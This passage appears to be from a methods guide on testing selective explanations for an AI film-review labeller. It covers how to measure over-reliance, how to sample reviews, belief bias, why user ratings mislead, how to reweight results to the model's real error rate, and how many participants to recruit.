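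Each person's profile was also used for one other person, so the "own" and "other" orders came from the same set of profiles and differed only in whether the profile matched the reader. Testers working with film reviews could swap selections between users in the same way. The result itself is weaker support for self-input, because twenty points is a surprisingly large gain from reordering six short sentences, and Munduku and Negre found no reliable effect on whether people accepted the recommendations. The experiment did not test whether people caught bad recommendations.

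Everyone in the seven groups should judge the ten sample reviews first, even people whose answers the software won't use. Otherwise, people who see their own selection will also have had more practice. A company that has already ruled out asking users for input can drop this step and the two groups that depend on it.

### Drawing the cases

Each participant should get a separate random sample of reviews from a pool that nobody used to build the system, and half the reviews in each sample should be wrongly labelled. In the 2023 experiments, participants all saw the same 20 reviews, and mistakes clustered in two of them.

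Suppose the effect of a display on over-reliance varies from review to review with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If everyone reads the same ten wrongly labelled reviews, the choice of those ten adds a standard error of 30/√10, or about 9.5 points, however many people take part. If people instead read different draws that together cover all of the roughly 74 mistakes in the 2023 test set, this standard error falls to 30/√74, or about 3.5 points.

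Lai and colleagues used fixed reviews to reduce variance, since groups that read the same reviews are easier to compare. A tester can keep this advantage by giving the first person in every group the same random set, the second person another set, and so on.

### Telling information from persuasion

How often people agree with the AI is a very poor measure of how good their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. If they follow only its correct answers, they are right every time. If they follow all of its wrong answers and half of its correct ones, they are right only a third of the time.

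Testers have to report agreement with correct and wrong predictions separately, but many don't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 experiments, of which 13 measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance.

An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) shows what to look for. In it, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a simulated AI assistant that was right half the time. Each of the assistant's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

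| What people saw | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | – |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | Persuades |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | Informs |

The explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers, as persuasion does, while the sources raised it only for correct answers and lowered it for wrong ones. The statistical test should check whether the display's effect on agreement depends on the AI being right. For sources it clearly did (p = 0.002), while for explanations the researchers reported no dependence. Testing correct and wrong answers separately for significance would be a mistake, because the effect can be significant for one and not the other even when the two effects don't reliably differ.

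Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. If a selective display lets users click a grey word to see its original colour, testers should record how many people do so before counting this option as a safeguard.

### What people believed beforehand

Even when they saw only the AI's answer, these participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so many people would have given the wrong answer without any AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that you can't tell from agreement alone whether someone followed an AI or reached the same answer independently.

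The usual solution is to ask people for an answer first, show them the AI's, and let them revise theirs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that 20 of 22 experiments did this, but researchers calculate over-reliance from the results in different ways. For example, suppose someone judges 20 reviews, of which the AI has labelled ten correctly and ten wrongly. Their first answers differ from seven of the wrong labels and three of the correct ones. After seeing the AI's labels, they switch to two of the wrong ones and keep their other answers on the wrongly labelled reviews.

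| Definition of over-reliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted, out of all wrong labels | 5/10 | 50% |
| Switches to a wrong label, out of wrong labels the person first disagreed with | 2/7 | 29% |
| Switches to a wrong label, out of all labels the person first disagreed with | 2/10 | 20% |

The review gives the third formula, and the 2023 film-review experiments used the first. The first formula is the most useful for a company that wants to know how many mistakes will get through. The second is better for finding out how many of those mistakes the AI caused.

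Asking people to answer before they see the AI's label can change the result, because it can make them think harder. The review lists such techniques among those that improved reliance. If the finished product will show the label immediately, the test should too, and the answers of the group without AI can be used to estimate what people would have answered on their own. For example, if that group gets 20% of the wrongly labelled reviews wrong, and people with selective explanations accept 35% of the wrong labels, about 15 percentage points of over-reliance are due to the AI.

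Prior beliefs can also change which explanation seems best. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is rather than by its logic. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats, although both are valid.

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) tested how this affects experiments on highlighted words. Participants read a question and a short passage, then guessed which words an AI model would pick as its answer. One model usually picked a sensible answer, while the other almost always picked the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. The highlights came from two methods, gradients and integrated gradients.

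| Correct guesses about the model's answer | No highlights | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Model that looks for the last word | 16% | 69% | 58% |

Integrated gradients did better with the sensible model, where people could rely on their own idea of the right answer, and worse with the odd one. In a second experiment, people used the highlights to choose the better of two models. When the weaker model was the odd one, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with gradients. When the weaker model also behaved fairly sensibly, they still chose correctly 85% of the time with gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, which is close to chance.

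Selective explanations are especially prone to this problem because their designers choose reasons that readers already find sensible. A test with only easy reviews will make the explanations look better than they are. Testers should also include reviews that people tend to misjudge, such as one that praises a director's earlier films at length before dismissing the new one. They can identify these reviews from the mistakes of the group without AI. They should then look at the cases where the AI makes the same mistake as most of that group. If over-reliance rises in those cases and falls elsewhere, the display is reinforcing what readers already thought.

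González and colleagues suggest other remedies, including clearer instructions and pay that rewards accuracy, since people rely more on prior beliefs when they hurry. They also suggest using invented subjects about which nobody has beliefs, but this suits selective explanations poorly because readers need to know the task to recognise a bad reason.

### Why ratings can't replace the test

Asking people whether they like or understand an explanation is much easier than counting the mistakes they catch, but it can lead you to choose the wrong design. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people judged from photographs whether meals were high in fat. An AI gave an answer and explained it with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four pictures of similar meals.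 Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they also trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the pictures and only 48% with the lists.

Asking people to predict the AI's answer, another common shortcut, also failed here. A separate group predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation and preferred the pictures. In interviews where people thought aloud while judging the meals, most also preferred the pictures, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations more closely. Thinking aloud is useful in a pilot, but it would distort the main test.

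Ratings can mislead even when people score each explanation individually. In the experiment with factual questions, participants rated how well each response justified its answer from 1 to 7, and explanations averaged 5.52 for correct answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. In some comparisons, the film-review participants said they understood the AI better even though they caught no more of its mistakes. In other research, people gave falsified feature scores similar ratings to genuine ones. Munduku and Negre also cite work by Tintarev and Masthoff in which personalised explanations made people more satisfied but worse at choosing.

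Asking users to flag the AI's errors is better than asking about satisfaction, but it doesn't measure their decisions. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts assessed teaching videos with an AI judge whose output contained planted errors. The experts flagged 44% of these errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

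Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may not use a tool they dislike. They just shouldn't decide which explanation to deploy.

### Adjusting for the model's real error rate

A test in which half the labels are wrong exaggerates the benefit of catching mistakes, so the tester should reweight the results to the model's real accuracy. If a display lowers over-reliance by Δo but also lowers agreement with correct labels by Δa, then accuracy changes by

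(1 − p) × Δo − p × Δa

where p is the model's real accuracy. This can turn a good result into a bad one. Suppose a display cuts over-reliance by 12.9 points and agreement with correct labels by 5. In a test with half the labels wrong, accuracy rises by about 4 points. For a model that is right 85.2% of the time, accuracy in practice would fall by 2.4 points. The display would break even only if it cost no more than about 2.2 points of agreement with correct labels.

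Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some may do more harm than others. If accepting a wrong label does five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, it should count five times as much, and the same display is then worth having. The company should set this ratio before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that favours the product.

The formula also assumes that people behave the same way when mistakes are rare, which they may not. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In one experiment, they missed more than half when only 10% of the images contained one. Users may overlook rare AI mistakes in the same way, so a display that passes the first test needs a second test at the real error rate. The second test takes longer, because with 14.8%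 of labels wrong, a person has to judge about 68 reviews to see ten mistakes.

### How many people to recruit

For a comparison between two groups, the standard formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of over-reliance across people. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If we assume σ is 25 points, the formula reduces to n = 9,800 / δ².

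| Difference in over-reliance | People per group | Total for seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9 points | 59 | 413 |
| 10 points | 98 | 686 |
| 5 points | 392 | 2,744 |

The first row shows the fall seen with panel input on random reviews, but planning for an effect that large would be risky. With about 40 people per group, the 2023 experiment had only a 64% chance of detecting such a fall under the same assumptions. When experiments that small find a significant effect, they tend to overestimate it. The experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* averaged about 309 participants. Split into seven groups, a sample of that size could reliably detect only differences of 15 points or more.

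Part of the 25 points is due to chance. Someone who accepts 40% of wrong labels in the long run will vary by about 15 points from one set of ten to the next. Giving each person 20 wrong labels instead of ten reduces this variation and lowers the number of people needed to detect a 5-point difference from 392 to about 317 per group.

Making several comparisons further increases the number of people needed. A strict correction for the six comparisons in the first table would raise it from 59 per group to about 91. A study needs fewer people if it names one main comparison in advance, such as the panel's selection against random greying, and treats the others as exploratory.

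It is harder to rule out that selective explanations make people agree less often with the model's correct labels, and even a small drop matters when the model is usually right. Agreement with correct labels probably varies less between people, but if its standard deviation is 12 points, detecting a 2-point drop takes about 565 people per group. A smaller test may show no significant drop even when the real drop is large enough to cancel the benefit, so the tester should report the range of drops consistent with the data.

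Showing every display to every participant would reduce these numbers, since each person would serve as their own comparison. The experiment with factual questions used this design, but it is less suitable here because someone who has seen "this" and "to" in red may remember that when the same words appear in grey.

A company that can recruit 400 participants would do better with four groups of 100 than with seven of 57. Four groups are enough to decide whether to use panel input. One sees the label alone, one sees the full explanation, one sees the explanation with random parts greyed out, and one sees the panel's selection. Self-input needs its own test, in which each participant sees their own selection, another user's or the panel's.
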